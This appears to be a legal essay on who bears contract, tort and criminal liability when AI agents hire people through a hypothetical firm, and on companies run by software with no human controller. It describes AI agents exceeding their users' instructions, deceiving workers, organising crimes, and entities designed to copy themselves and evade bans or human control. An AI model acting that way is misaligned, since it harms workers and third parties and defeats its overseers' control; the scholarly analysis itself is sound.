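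In Case C, the landlord can turn only to the worker. The worker may truthfully say that she rented the unit for someone else, but she can't identify that person. The Singapore Court of Appeal considered this problem in a dispute over a duck-rice stall. The trial judge had found that the seller signed the licence for an undisclosed principal, without deciding who the principal was. The appeal judges rejected this "halfway house" and would have treated the seller as the principal. They reasoned that the food-court operator couldn't claim the seller was acting for someone else without identifying that person, and that a seller suing on behalf of a principal would also have to name the principal.

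The business in that case really belonged to the seller's family, so the rule led to the right person. In Case C, it would lead to someone who knew no more than the landlord. The rule still makes sense from the landlord's point of view, since he made a bargain with a real person and someone has to pay for the unit.

### What can the landlord find out by suing?

He can find out a lot about who opened the accounts, if the debt justifies the legal costs. In an ordinary US civil case, he could demand the worker's messages with her manager and question her under oath. He could also subpoena the work platform and the payment firm for the account holder's details. Federal privacy law generally stops a communications provider from handing over the contents of messages in a civil case, but it does not protect the customer's name in the same way. An English court can order a business that has become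 involved in someone else's wrongdoing, even innocently, to identify the wrongdoer. A small-claims case over two months' rent would usually give him much less access to this kind of information.

Suing quickly may hurt the landlord, because in England he must choose irrevocably between the agent and the hidden principal once he knows about both. Starting a case against one of them is not always a final choice. In *Clarkson Booker v Andjel* (1964), a seller started a case against the principal, which then went into liquidation, and the Court of Appeal held that the seller could still obtain judgment against the agent.

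Obtaining a judgment against the worker is riskier for a creditor, because it may bar a later claim against the hidden principal. In an Irish case from 1894, reproduced on legalguide.ie, suppliers to a pub obtained a judgment against the man who appeared to run it, then learned that his father owned the business. The judge said that he "would rather decide otherwise", but held that the suppliers could no longer sue the father, even though they hadn't known he existed when they sued the son. The American Restatement is more favorable to creditors. Under it, a judgment against the worker does not release the hidden principal until someone has paid it, although some states have kept versions of the older rule.

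Even so, the AI may never come to light. The landlord has to prove that the worker signed, that she was acting for the firm and that the rent is unpaid, but not who or what typed the instructions. In Case A, the firm's lawyer could pay him after the first letter, and he would learn the firm's name but nothing about its manager. The AI becomes relevant only if someone disputes authority, as the founder in Case B might well do.

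### Who owes the worker her pay?

The worker made two contracts. In her own contract with Harbour Goods, she is the third party and the AI manager deals with her on someone else's behalf. That changes how well the undisclosed principal doctrine protects her.

In Case A the firm owes her the money. Software wrote the offer, but the firm used the software to hire people, so the offer was the firm's. A company also can't easily disown what its program tells a customer. Riedl and Desai mention an Air Canada chatbot that promised a passenger a cheaper fare than the airline's policy allowed. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal made the airline compensate the passenger, and did not accept that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

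The worker's mistaken belief that her manager was human does not cancel her right to be paid. If the AI agent had told her it was human, she might be able to end the contract for misrepresentation. Silence alone would not usually be enough, unless a statute required disclosure. Employment law also decides whether she is an employee or a freelancer, which affects what she is owed beyond the agreed price.

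She has a claim for the rent as well. A principal normally has to reimburse an agent for what she properly spent on the job. If the landlord makes her pay, she can ask the firm for the money back, which moves the risk to the business that wanted the unit. In Case B she would make both claims against the founder, and she would have to win the same argument about instruments that the landlord would. The founder may owe her money even though he didn't know about her or her work.

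When a human agent hides her principal, or claims to have one who doesn't exist, the third party can usually sue the agent. The doctrine therefore leaves at least one person liable as long as the agent is human. In Case C, this protects the landlord, because the worker signed, but it doesn't protect the worker, because her manager is a program, which can't be sued or made to pay for claiming an authority it never had.

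The worker might be able to sue the person whose account the AI agent used. Section 2.05 of the Restatement applies to someone who never gave another authority but "intentionally or carelessly" caused a belief that a transaction was on that person's behalf. If the client profile showed the user's real name, and he had given an AI agent his login and payment card with no limits, the worker could argue that he had been careless. She would also have to show that she justifiably relied on the belief. If she had seen only the name Harbour Goods, she would struggle to show that she believed she was working for him.

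A court might instead order a person who knowingly kept the benefit of her work to pay what it was worth. That doesn't help much if her work produced only a room full of boxes that nobody claims. In practice, her best protection may be a platform that holds the client's money until the job is done, as RentAHuman says it does, because there is then at least some money she can try to claim.

She might be able to sue the company that supplied the AI. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) suggests that a provider of AI agents for transactions could be its customer's agent in law. A court would then ask what authority the customer had given the provider, what the provider had told outsiders about that authority, and whether the customer had approved the transaction afterwards. This would again place a legal person between the customer and outsiders. It is far from an established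 rule, however, and a provider that merely rents out a general-purpose model would say that it had never agreed to act for anyone.

### Is it enough to treat the AI as a tool?

DeMott's comparison with typewriters and fax machines helps the landlord and the worker in practice, because they only need to find the person who used the software. They don't need to understand it or show that anyone foresaw what it would do. On this view, agency law adds little when a firm's AI agent makes a contract, because the firm is making the contract itself.

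Other scholars think agency law has more to offer. Kolt uses it to identify problems that arise when people delegate tasks to AI agents. Riedl and Desai agree that software is not the same as a human agent, but argue that computer scientists have neglected the question of what the third party knows, which agency law takes seriously. They call this the disclosure problem. The threat of personal liability gives a human agent a reason to name her principal, but it does not work on software.

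Riedl and Desai think existing online commerce will solve much of the problem. A seller's system usually requires a card or an account before it completes a sale, so the seller gets either the buyer's identity or a financial firm willing to guarantee the payment. They worry more about dealings that require neither, or require one only after a long negotiation. Someone could then have an AI agent make promises on their behalf and back out if the deal turned bad. They warn developers who leave disclosure out of an AI agent's training that a future court might hold them liable for the harm it causes.

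The storage unit rental passes the payment check in a way that they do not discuss. The human worker acts as a go-between and gives the landlord's system a valid name and payment, so the transaction looks complete. Training the AI agent to be honest would help only if it told the worker whom it represented and she passed this on.

Scholars also disagree about whether an AI agent has only one principal. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use "shadow principals" for the developers, platforms and advertisers whose aims an AI agent may serve alongside its user's. Lee, in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* (a work in progress due for publication in 2027), writes that many scholars find agency law a natural framework for AI agents, while many others doubt that it fits.

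Their influence can be direct. Riedl and Desai point to a 2025 OpenAI document under which the company's models should put the platform's and developer's instructions above the user's. *AI Agents are not ready*, a paper on the limits of the agency analogy, describes "layered control", in which each layer can add preferences that differ from the user's. A user who tells an AI agent to find the cheapest storage unit might get one the platform was paid to promote.

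A shadow principal is not necessarily a principal in law, though. The website sponsor in DeMott's example was not one, because it had no right of control. An AI company is often in the reverse position, since it can restrict what its model does but has no interest in whether Harbour Goods rents a unit. It would look more like a principal if it used its control to steer the worker's business towards its own partners.

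The instrument theory is harder to defend when nobody can foresee or steer what the software does. Unlike a typewriter, an AI agent can work out that it needs storage, find a worker and persuade her to rent it. In *B2C2 v Quoine* (2019), a Singapore case about automated cryptocurrency trades at roughly 250 times the market price, the trial judge looked to the programmer's state of mind to decide what the trading program's owner knew. But that program always gave the same output for the same input, and the judge left open how the law should treat an AI that might be said to have a mind of its own.

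The fact that an AI acted unexpectedly seems a weak reason on its own to release its user from a contract. Principals are already bound when human agents use bad judgment within their authority, and the UNCITRAL model law treats even unexpected actions as the user's in most cases. A founder who chose an unpredictable system and stood to profit from it is also better placed to bear the loss than a landlord who had never heard of it. Injuries and crimes raise different questions because a court may need to ask what a person intended or should have foreseen.

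The lack of steering matters more when it leaves no identifiable user. In Case B, someone at least set the AI agent to work on this business. In Case C, a person may have asked an AI agent to earn some money, or only to tidy his inbox, and it started Harbour Goods without telling him. The model law attributes the agent's actions to the person who uses the system "for that purpose". A court could fairly easily treat Harbour Goods as part of earning money, but it would be very hard to treat renting a storage unit as part of tidying an inbox. If the court won't read the purpose that broadly, the worker has nobody to bill.

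## Who is liable when a worker causes harm on an AI's instructions?

A worker is liable for harm she causes carelessly, whoever or whatever gave her instructions. If she is an employee, her employer is usually liable too, which helps the victim because employers tend to have money or insurance. Under criminal law, a worker who unknowingly carries out someone else's crime is not guilty, but the person who used her is. If an AI agent came up with the crime by itself, there may be no guilty person.

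Suppose the AI manager at Harbour Goods asks the worker to drive some boxes from the storage unit to a customer across town. It sends her a route and gives her 25 minutes. She speeds to get there in time and knocks a cyclist off his bike. No reported decision from 2025 or 2026 seems to deal with such a case, so lawyers have to reason from older rules and recent disputes about other software.

### Does the worker have an employer?

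An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was not at fault. Lawyers call this vicarious liability or, in the United States, *respondeat superior*. A business is generally not liable for the carelessness of an independent contractor. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the test for distinguishing an employee from a contractor is whether the business controls how the person works or only the result.

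A taxi passenger doesn't employ the driver, even though he chooses the destination and may ask her to hurry. The AI manager at Harbour Goods controls much more of the work, since it sets the route as well as the deadline, and it has directed the same worker for weeks. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a commentary by an Iranian lawyer who signed up to RentAHuman, argues that the more exactly an algorithm specifies a task, the stronger the case that the worker is an employee. That seems right for a delivery driver but less convincing for a single errand such as photographing a street sign at noon, where even very exact instructions may describe only the result.

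Judges disagree about the employment status of drivers who take instructions from an app. In *Uber v Aslam* (2021), the UK Supreme Court held that Uber's drivers were "workers" entitled to the minimum wage, largely because Uber tightly controlled their routes and fares. JURIST reports that an Amsterdam appeal court reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers in January 2026, and that France's highest court had reversed its earlier position in July 2025, after Uber changed its app. Even the British ruling would not settle the cyclist's claim, because "worker" is a British category between employee and self-employed, and English courts decide vicarious liability separately. They extend it to relationships that closely resemble employment.

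In *Aslam*, software delivered the instructions, but the court treated Uber as being in control. The same reasoning fits Case A. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that a deployer who can configure, restrict and shut down an AI agent probably has enough control to be held responsible for it. One could easily extend this reasoning to say that the firm also controls the people the agent directs.

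Mukherjee and Chang are more doubtful in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026), arguing that an employer may lack the necessary control over an AI that acts autonomously and unpredictably. But a construction company still controls its crew when the foreman makes decisions that head office didn't expect. The founder in Case B still has the right to give orders, although he no longer uses it. In Case C, the worker probably has no employer.

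Whether the worker is an employee or a contractor also matters if she is hurt herself. Mixon (2026), in *AI is hiring*, asks who counts as the employer if a gig worker breaks an ankle in a warehouse while taking photographs for an AI agent. In most American states, an employee could claim compensation without proving that anyone was at fault, but a contractor could not.

### Who was careless?

Vicarious liability depends on a wrong by the worker. If she drove carefully and a badly packed box leaked something harmful on the customer's floor, she may have done nothing wrong, in which case an employer would not be vicariously liable. The customer would have to show that someone else was negligent, perhaps by letting an AI agent ship goods without any check on the boxes' contents. The cyclist could make a similar argument about the 25-minute deadline. Neither claim depends on whether the worker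 is an employee.

In 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group of lawyers, published a statement on how English law treats harm caused by AI. The statement does not bind judges, though they have relied on the taskforce's earlier work. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* explains that negligence often determines who pays when the parties have no contract. According to Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, the taskforce thinks developers and deployers are likely to be liable for what an AI does autonomously unless the harm was unforeseeable. It seems easy to foresee an AI agent setting drivers impossible deadlines.

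Since 1 January 2026, as Baker Botts explains, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Defendants can still contest causation and foreseeability. The founder in Case B could therefore argue that nobody could have predicted the accident, but not simply that the AI caused it.

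In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) would often place liability on the AI's developer or deployer. In one of Yao's examples, Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao compares a user who sets only the goal to someone who hires an independent contractor and is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. The company that built or deployed the AI without a spending limit or a confirmation step might be liable instead.

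Yao compares an AI agent that abandons the user's goal altogether to an employee on a "frolic", the traditional term for leaving the job to pursue one's own ends. An employer is not liable for a frolic, and Yao would make the developer strictly liable for a defective design. A rushed delivery would not count as a frolic, because it serves the goal of selling goods.

The law can reasonably excuse a contractor's client partly because the victim can sue the contractor. Nobody can sue an AI agent, which weakens the comparison between the two. Yao's proposal protects the cyclist only if he can find a developer or deployer and prove that its design was at fault.

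A revised EU directive on defective products may make that easier. Member states must put it into national law by December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes the producer strictly liable for defects, including those that arise as the system learns after release. If the producer withholds technical evidence that a court has ordered it to hand over, the court presumes the product was defective.

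Arbel and colleagues argue that liability doesn't deter anyone if no human could practicably have prevented the harm. They may be right about deterrence, but liability can also compensate the injured cyclist for medical bills.

### When is the worker an innocent agent?

In criminal law, an innocent agent is someone whom another person uses to commit a crime without her knowledge. She need not be an agent in the contract-law sense. Krook gives the example of *Saunders and Archer*, an old English case in which a man poisoned an apple and gave it to his wife, who handed it to their child. The child died, and the court convicted the husband of murder. American federal law has a similar rule for anyone who "willfully causes" another person to commit a criminal act.

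Suppose the worker's boxes contain stolen goods. If she doesn't know they are stolen, she is not guilty of handling them. If a manager at the firm in Case A knew and used the AI agent to arrange the delivery, he is guilty, however many programs and unknowing people he acted through.

An AI agent might choose to deal in stolen goods because they are the cheapest way to meet a sales target. The worker is innocent, the AI has no mind that a court can find guilty, and the person who set the target wanted only to sell more. The doctrine of innocent agency lets a court treat the worker's act as that person's, but it doesn't let the court attribute to them a guilty intention they didn't have.

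Identifying the company does not solve this problem. In *AI and the Law* (2025), the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, considers a company whose AI writes to investors without human review. PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges* quotes its conclusion that the employees "did not therefore know that the false statements were being made". An offence that requires such knowledge would be hard to prove even in Case A.

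### How wide is the gap?

Krook calls this a "responsibility gap", a term the philosopher Andreas Matthias coined in 2004 for harm caused by machines that their makers can neither predict nor control. His introduction describes three scenarios in which an AI agent organises a crime through hired workers. Krook uses "user" to mean the person who gives the agent its goal.

| Scenario | Is the user guilty? | Is the developer guilty? | Is the worker guilty? |
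|---|---|---|---|
| The AI agent goes beyond a lawful instruction | No | No | Depends on what she knew |
| The user is anonymous and their intention unknown | No | Unlikely | Depends on what she knew |
| Several AI agents divide up the work | Depends on intention | Very unlikely | Depends on what she knew |

Krook also considers a user who plans the crime and a group of users acting together. Across all five scenarios, he counts 20 possible outcomes and finds someone clearly liable in only one, the user who planned the crime. This count overstates the gap in liability because five of the outcomes concern the AI agent itself, which cannot be guilty under present law. It also includes the anonymous user, who is guilty if he intended the crime, even though the police haven't found him.

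Krook would change the law for everyone involved except the AI:

- **Users** would be strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of intention or carelessness, for risks that are common knowledge. Deliberately bypassing an AI's safeguards to do harm would be a crime. He compares releasing an AI agent to letting a dangerous animal escape.
- **Workers** would have to take reasonable care when an AI agent gives them suspicious orders, and would also be strictly liable for commonly known risks.
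- **Developers** would be strictly liable for harm to the public on a large scale. Courts could also infer a company's state of mind from its systems and policies, as Australian courts have begun to do.

Strict liability for workers is the hardest proposal to defend. The innocent agency doctrine protects the storage-unit worker because she didn't know what was in the boxes, and strict liability would partly remove that protection. She also has the least information of anyone involved. If a worker suspects a crime and deliberately avoids asking, courts can already treat that as knowledge. A duty to ask questions would be more reasonable, though it would help little if the AI agent answered with a plausible lie.

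### Can existing law reach the humans?

Some crimes require only recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* discusses Marjorie Knoller, a Californian who kept two powerful dogs despite repeated warnings and about 30 incidents. The dogs killed a neighbour, and a jury convicted her of murder. The California Supreme Court later held that this kind of murder requires the defendant to be aware of endangering someone's life. An Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over a fuel-tank fire in one of its Pinto cars. A founder who had read several complaints about dangerous deliveries would be closer to Knoller. The founder in Case B has read nothing, and inattention is usually negligence rather than recklessness.

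Work platforms are easier to find than founders, but hard to convict of helping with a crime. Just Security contrasts Backpage, whose staff rewrote prostitution advertisements to get them past moderation, with FedEx, which shipped drugs for online pharmacies like any other parcel. Two Backpage officers pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three more, while prosecutors dropped the FedEx case four days into the trial. A platform that only carries an AI agent's job posts looks more like FedEx. A breach of a civil duty of care would be easier to prove. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Operational Agency* that an operator who lets AI agents interact without moderation has made a safety decision that courts can judge, and the argument could extend to platforms where AI agents hire people.

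Their main proposal, Operational Agency, would use an AI's observable traits as evidence against the humans behind it, without treating the AI as a person. A court would treat the goals built into the system as evidence of what its makers or users intended, its predictions as evidence of what they could have foreseen, and its safeguards as evidence of how much care they took.

In the cyclist's case, the goal might be to complete as many deliveries a day as possible. A log might show that the AI agent estimated the journey at 40 minutes but allowed only 25, and the software might have had no rule against setting a deadline shorter than its own estimate. Together, these facts would make a strong negligence case without anyone having to work out what the AI "meant".

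Mukherjee and Chang see the beginnings of this approach in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. In May 2025, a Florida federal judge refused to dismiss a product liability claim about a chatbot, distinguishing the chatbot's design from the content of what it wrote. The judge did not find the company liable.

Operational Agency works less well for crimes that require actual knowledge, because a prediction in a log that nobody read doesn't show what anybody knew. Mukherjee and Chang also accept that nobody would be at fault under it for behaviour that was truly unforeseeable. A court can examine a system's goals and safeguards only after someone has established whose system it is.

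### Would a court case reveal who is behind the AI?

An injury claim is more likely than a claim for rent to reveal the AI, because the instructions may have been careless. Yao would have courts examine the full log of prompts, actions and approvals to determine whether a human set a goal, whether the harmful step followed from that goal, whether the AI agent had permission to take it, and whether a risky step needed confirmation. If the party that controlled the logs failed to keep them, a court could assume that the missing logs would have hurt that party's case. Courts can also order companies to preserve records, and Krook cites the *New York Times* lawsuit against Microsoft as a precedent for preserving AI chat logs.

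In Case A, the worker's messages and payments would lead to the firm, and the firm's logs would show that an AI agent set the deadline. But if the firm's insurer accepts that the worker was an employee who drove too fast, it may pay the cyclist without anyone asking who or what wrote the instructions.

In Case B, payment records would probably lead to the founder, and logs would show what he asked the AI to do and when he last checked on it. His long absence could be the best evidence against him in a negligence claim. It could also be his best defence in a prosecution, unless investigators found warnings that he had read and ignored.

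In Case C, the AI vendor's logs might identify a customer who had asked for something harmless, but they would also help to clear him. If another AI agent created the one that hired the worker, the logs might not identify a customer at all. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, some agents created this way disappear once their task is finished, and without a record of who authorised them, investigators may be unable to connect them to any customer. The cyclist might still win a product liability claim against a developer, but that would compensate him without identifying anyone behind Harbour Goods.

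The police would still have the worker's name. Krook warns that they may have a strong incentive to hold her responsible if she is the only human they can identify. In a similar case, after an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the backup driver, who had been streaming a television show. That driver had been hired to watch the road, whereas the Harbour Goods worker had no such job. Her messages with the manager would be her best evidence that she didn't know what was in the boxes.

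## Can a company exist with no human in control?

A company can probably exist with no human in control, at least on paper and in some American states, though no court seems to have ruled on it. This matters because a company, unlike software, is a legal person, so an AI that controls one can make contracts and hire and pay people in the company's name.

This could help the worker in Case C, who may otherwise have nobody to bill. If Harbour Goods is a validly formed company, it owes her the money even if no human has ever run it. Powell, in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, calls this "indirect" personhood, because the program, which the law still treats as a tool, directs a company that the law treats as a person.

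### From thought experiment to business form

Meir Dan-Cohen, a legal philosopher, imagined a "personless corporation" in his 1986 book *Rights, Persons, and Organizations*. The company buys back all its own shares, so it has no outside owners, and then replaces its managers and workers with computers. Dan-Cohen wanted to show that an organisation is distinct from the people in it.

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, identified the limited liability company (LLC) as a business form that might allow this. An LLC is an American type of company whose owners, called members, don't personally owe its debts and can run it largely as they like under a private contract called an operating agreement. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, described software that runs a vending machine business and pays people in Bitcoin to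 install and restock the machines. A founder would set up an LLC, write into the operating agreement that the company does whatever the software decides, transfer the software to the company and then withdraw, leaving the LLC with no members.

The last step is the doubtful one, because many states base their LLC statutes on the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law under which an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern argues that this is only a default rule, which the operating agreement can change. On an Oxford University law blog, Bayern (2019) also pointed to New York's statute, which allows 180 days "or such other period" as the agreement sets.

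### Two companies that own each other

A second version avoids the problem by making sure that each company always has a member. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes four steps, which rely on fairly ordinary statutory terms:

1. A founder forms two LLCs, A and B, and is the only member of each. Single-member LLCs are common and uncontroversial.
2. The founder gives each LLC an operating agreement that leaves its decisions to software. The uniform act lets the agreement govern "the activities of the company and the conduct of those activities".
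3. A becomes a member of B, and B becomes a member of A. A member has to be a "person", but the act's definition of that word includes companies.
4. The founder withdraws from both. Each LLC still has one member, so the 90-day rule never comes into play.

In a similar case, Delaware corporate law bars a subsidiary from voting the shares it holds in its parent, because directors could otherwise use those votes to keep themselves in office. LLC statutes typically have no such rule and don't require annual meetings. Neither LLC would need to vote anyway, since the operating agreement leaves every decision to the software.

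Humans could also remain as members without power. Bayern imagines an LLC with 1,000 members, mostly strangers to each other, in which any new decision needs the agreement of 990. The founder pays 20 of them to vote no every time, which blocks every new decision. A list of the members would then name 1,000 real people, but none of them would control the company.

Such a company would still be subject to outside law, and a state could regulate, sue or dissolve it. If it ignored a lawsuit, it would lose by default, so Bayern thinks the software would need to be able to hire a lawyer.

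The paired companies are closer to Case B than to Case C, because a human knowingly set them up. But the founder in Case B has only stopped paying attention and could start again at any time, whereas Bayern's founder has given up the legal power to interfere. LoPucki (2018) uses the same distinction in *Algorithmic Entities*. He counts a company as an algorithmic entity, one that software controls with no human controller, only if the human who created the software can no longer modify it. The business in Case B therefore doesn't qualify.

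Bayern compares legal personhood to fire, because anyone who has it can pass it on. Case C could arise a step later, if the software in charge of A and B formed a third company to rent storage units. It could do this without any human ever knowing about the company.

### Do the statutes really allow it?

Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, thinks a company cannot exist with no human in control, and argues against Bayern's reading of the LLC statutes in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). According to Bayern, the main objection under New York law is that the statute defines an LLC as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons", so an organisation with no members is no longer an LLC. Scherer also argues that the uniform act expects members or managers to run the company, and that judges would reject a reading that led to an absurd result.

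Bayern replies that a definition can't override the rules that follow it, and that New York's own rules let an LLC continue for a time after its last member leaves. Virginia lets founders create an LLC with no members and sets no default deadline for adding one. Even a dissolved LLC continues to exist while someone settles its affairs, which can take years, and it can still sue and be sued.

Bayern seems to have the stronger argument about the wording, but the Virginia example is weaker than it looks. Such rules are mainly for "shelf" companies, which a founder registers in advance and leaves unused until someone needs one. Bayern accepts that these differ from a company that does business under software control, and a judge could reasonably decide that the legislature meant the rule only for shelf companies.

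Scherer's point about definitions is less useful against two companies that own each other, because each has a member that is a legal person. A judge would have to look beyond the formal ownership and find that the pair had no real member.

Scherer accepts that an AI could effectively control an LLC. Bayern quotes him as seeing no provisions "that would obviously prevent or even discourage such a setup". So he and Bayern mostly disagree about whether a human has to keep some formal position in the company. This matters to an investigator, because a remaining member is someone to question, and a sole member could normally rewrite the operating agreement and take back control. It matters less to the worker, since members don't usually have to pay an LLC's debts.

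### Human directors and registered agents

Corporations have stricter rules than LLCs. Delaware law requires every corporate director to be a "natural person", meaning a human, and Bayern originally concluded that an autonomous corporation was impossible. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, an article in the *Northwestern University Law Review*, also treats human management as mandatory for corporations but not for other firms. It recommends keeping this division and allowing AI managers only in private, noncorporate firms, because corporations tend to be larger and could do more damage.

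LoPucki disputes that a corporation must have a board. Delaware's statute puts a board in charge "except as may be otherwise provided" in the statute or the corporation's own certificate of incorporation. To test this exception, he formed BA 230 Corporation in 2016, and Delaware granted the charter even though the certificate gave the corporation no board and made another company, BA 230 LLC, its manager.

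This is decent evidence that a Delaware corporation can do without a board. But it is not a court ruling, and an office that registers companies doesn't usually examine whether their internal arrangements would survive a lawsuit. LoPucki also didn't put software in charge, and presumably controlled BA 230 LLC himself.

Other countries make it harder to have a company with no human in control. The UK's Companies Act 2006 requires every company to have at least one human director. Singapore requires at least one director who ordinarily lives there. In Germany, shareholders who deliberately or very carelessly let someone who is not allowed to be a director run the company may have to compensate it for the damage. If a court applied that rule to software, founders would have a good reason not to leave software in charge of the company.

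A human director doesn't guarantee human control, however. Some nominee directors agree to follow any instructions they receive. LoPucki cites two people who were each listed as directors of more than 4,000 companies, so they can't have given each one much thought. A director who simply obeys software breaks the law almost everywhere, because directors must act in what they believe to be the company's best interests. But that duty is enforced only if someone notices the breach and has a reason to complain.

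British law also recognises a "shadow director", a person whose instructions the directors are accustomed to follow. Since software isn't a person, this could apply to someone who uses an AI to direct the board, but not to the AI. In Case C there might be no shadow director, even though the directors were following instructions every day.

American LLCs don't need directors, but they do need a registered agent, a person or firm with a local address who accepts legal papers for the company. The landlord in the storage-unit example would therefore know where to send a lawsuit against Harbour Goods. He still might not find a human in control, because a registered agent has no duty to run the company and may know very little about it.

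### Why does LoPucki expect crime?

LoPucki thinks algorithmic entities would do best in crime and other antisocial activities, because they have the greatest advantage there over companies that humans control. The police can threaten a human controller with prison, and friends or colleagues can shame her into stopping. A company run by software has only its money and property to lose. The software would also lack sympathy for its victims unless someone had programmed it in, so it might do things that even a fairly ruthless person would refuse to do.

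It could copy itself as well. LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions, each with a 90 per cent chance of banning algorithmic entities. An entity with a copy in each could expect one copy to survive. (If the ten decided independently, there would be about a 65 per cent chance of at least one surviving. The odds would be worse if legislatures followed each other's example.)

Software can commit a crime without a company. LoPucki's example is a program that encrypts people's files and demands a ransom in Bitcoin. But without a company, the money would be hard to spend in the ordinary economy, because the program couldn't rent premises, open a bank account or enforce a contract. It could pretend to be a human, but that would be fraud, and someone might discover that the human didn't exist.

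A company would give the AI a genuine identity. Customers and suppliers are used to dealing with a company's changing employees, so they wouldn't find it strange never to meet the owner. The storage-unit worker already does part of this job for Harbour Goods.

Bayern doubts that companies with no human in control add much danger, since software can already do the same things with the help of one willing person. LoPucki answers that a helper can be frightened, arrested or talked out of helping. He also thinks some founders would give up control to make it harder for prosecutors to prove intent.

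The point about deterrence is strong, but LoPucki is making a prediction and offers no example of such a company. He may also underestimate how much the company would depend on others. A bank can freeze its account, and if the AI runs on a commercial model, the vendor can cut off access. These threats would be less effective against software that ran an openly available model on rented computers and kept its money in cryptocurrency.

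### Why is a ban difficult?

A founder can form a company almost anywhere and do business almost everywhere else, while the law of the place of formation continues to govern the company's internal affairs. If one state banned algorithmic entities, founders could form them in another. Existing companies could often transfer their registration there too, without moving their staff or property.

Governments have a financial reason to attract companies with no human in control. LoPucki reports that company fees and taxes provided more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue in the mid-2000s. He expects governments in this position to compete by regulating less. President Javier Milei of Argentina already seems interested in the AI market. He proposed "non-human corporations" in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too?*

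Several American states are moving in the opposite direction. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts bills in twelve states since 2022 that would deny AI legal personhood, declare it non-conscious or take a related step. By mid-2026, four had become law.

| State | Year | What the law does |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 2022 | Denies legal personhood to AI and other nonhumans |
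| North Dakota | 2023 | Prevents government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person |
| Utah | 2024 | Prevents courts and government bodies from recognising AI, land, plants or bodies of water as legal persons |
| Tennessee | 2026 | Excludes AI from the definition of legal personhood |

The first three dates come from The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The descriptions of the Idaho and Utah laws come from Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban*, and Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* describes North Dakota's law as similar. The Regulatory Review still listed Tennessee's bill as pending in June 2026, but AI Law Wiki's *Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that the governor had already signed it.

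Oklahoma came close when its House of Representatives passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but the bill doesn't seem to have become law. In June, HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) described a new act on AI in schools as one of the few exceptions to the state's lack of AI regulation.

The four enacted laws probably don't affect Bayern's structure, because it doesn't require the AI to be a legal person. The LLC is the legal person, and the AI is something it owns or uses. A court in Utah could refuse to treat the AI manager at Harbour Goods as a legal person and still enforce a contract with Harbour Goods LLC.

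Two other bills would come closer to addressing the problem. One in the Ohio General Assembly would, as introduced, ban AI systems from serving as an "officer, director, manager, or similar role" in any company or partnership and void any such appointment. A bill in the Missouri House of Representatives has a similar ban. Neither was among the four laws passed by mid-2026.

Even these bans might leave gaps. In the paired structure, no one appoints the AI to anything. Each company is the other's member, and its operating agreement requires it to follow the software's output. A judge could call that a "similar role", since the AI does everything a manager would do. The bans also don't settle what happens to contracts the company has already made. If voiding the appointment also voided those contracts, the law would hurt the worker and the landlord more than the software.

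### Companies built to run on software

Some states have passed laws to accommodate organisations that run partly on software. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) keeps its rules in programs on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger, and its members usually vote with digital tokens. Wyoming's original 2021 DAO statute allowed an LLC to be "algorithmically managed", but only if its programs could be updated. That condition didn't guarantee that a human would make the updates.

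Utah has gone further in one respect. Its DAO Act gives an organisation that has never registered as a company the same legal status as an LLC (Schwinger, 2023, *Can the autonomous remain anonymous?*). The act took effect in January 2024, the same year that Utah denied personhood to AI. The two laws are compatible because the DAO Act gives legal status to the organisation, not its software.

These statutes weren't designed for organisations without people. But *Legal personhood corporate ownership and formation*, a forum post on legal rights for digital minds, points out that an AI can hold voting tokens. If AI systems held most of them, they could control what the organisation did. The post also raises the possibility that they could elect another AI as its administrator under some state laws. This is speculative, and the post describes it only as something legislators have left open.

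### Who would take the question to court?

Nobody is publicly known to have put two LLCs under an AI's control and then given up the power to stop it. Luna's shop in San Francisco is far from an example, because Andon Labs holds the lease and employs the staff. If someone did this, the first legal challenge might take years to arrive.

Bayern gives the example of a robot whose LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours find out who lives there and object. It isn't obvious what law the robot has broken or what a judge should do. Giving the house back to the seller would be unfair if the seller also kept the money, and the neighbours haven't lost anything. Bayern thinks courts would be reluctant to undo ordinary transactions just because a company had an unusual structure.

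That seems right for a house that everyone was happy to sell. An unpaid creditor might have more reason to attack the structure, to reach the founder's own money. LoPucki cites a 1989 Louisiana appeal court ruling that if a corporation never issued share certificates, judges can work out who really owns it from all the facts. A court might take a similar approach to an LLC whose founder had "withdrawn" but still received its profits. A state's attorney general could also ask a court to dissolve the company, particularly if it had broken the law.

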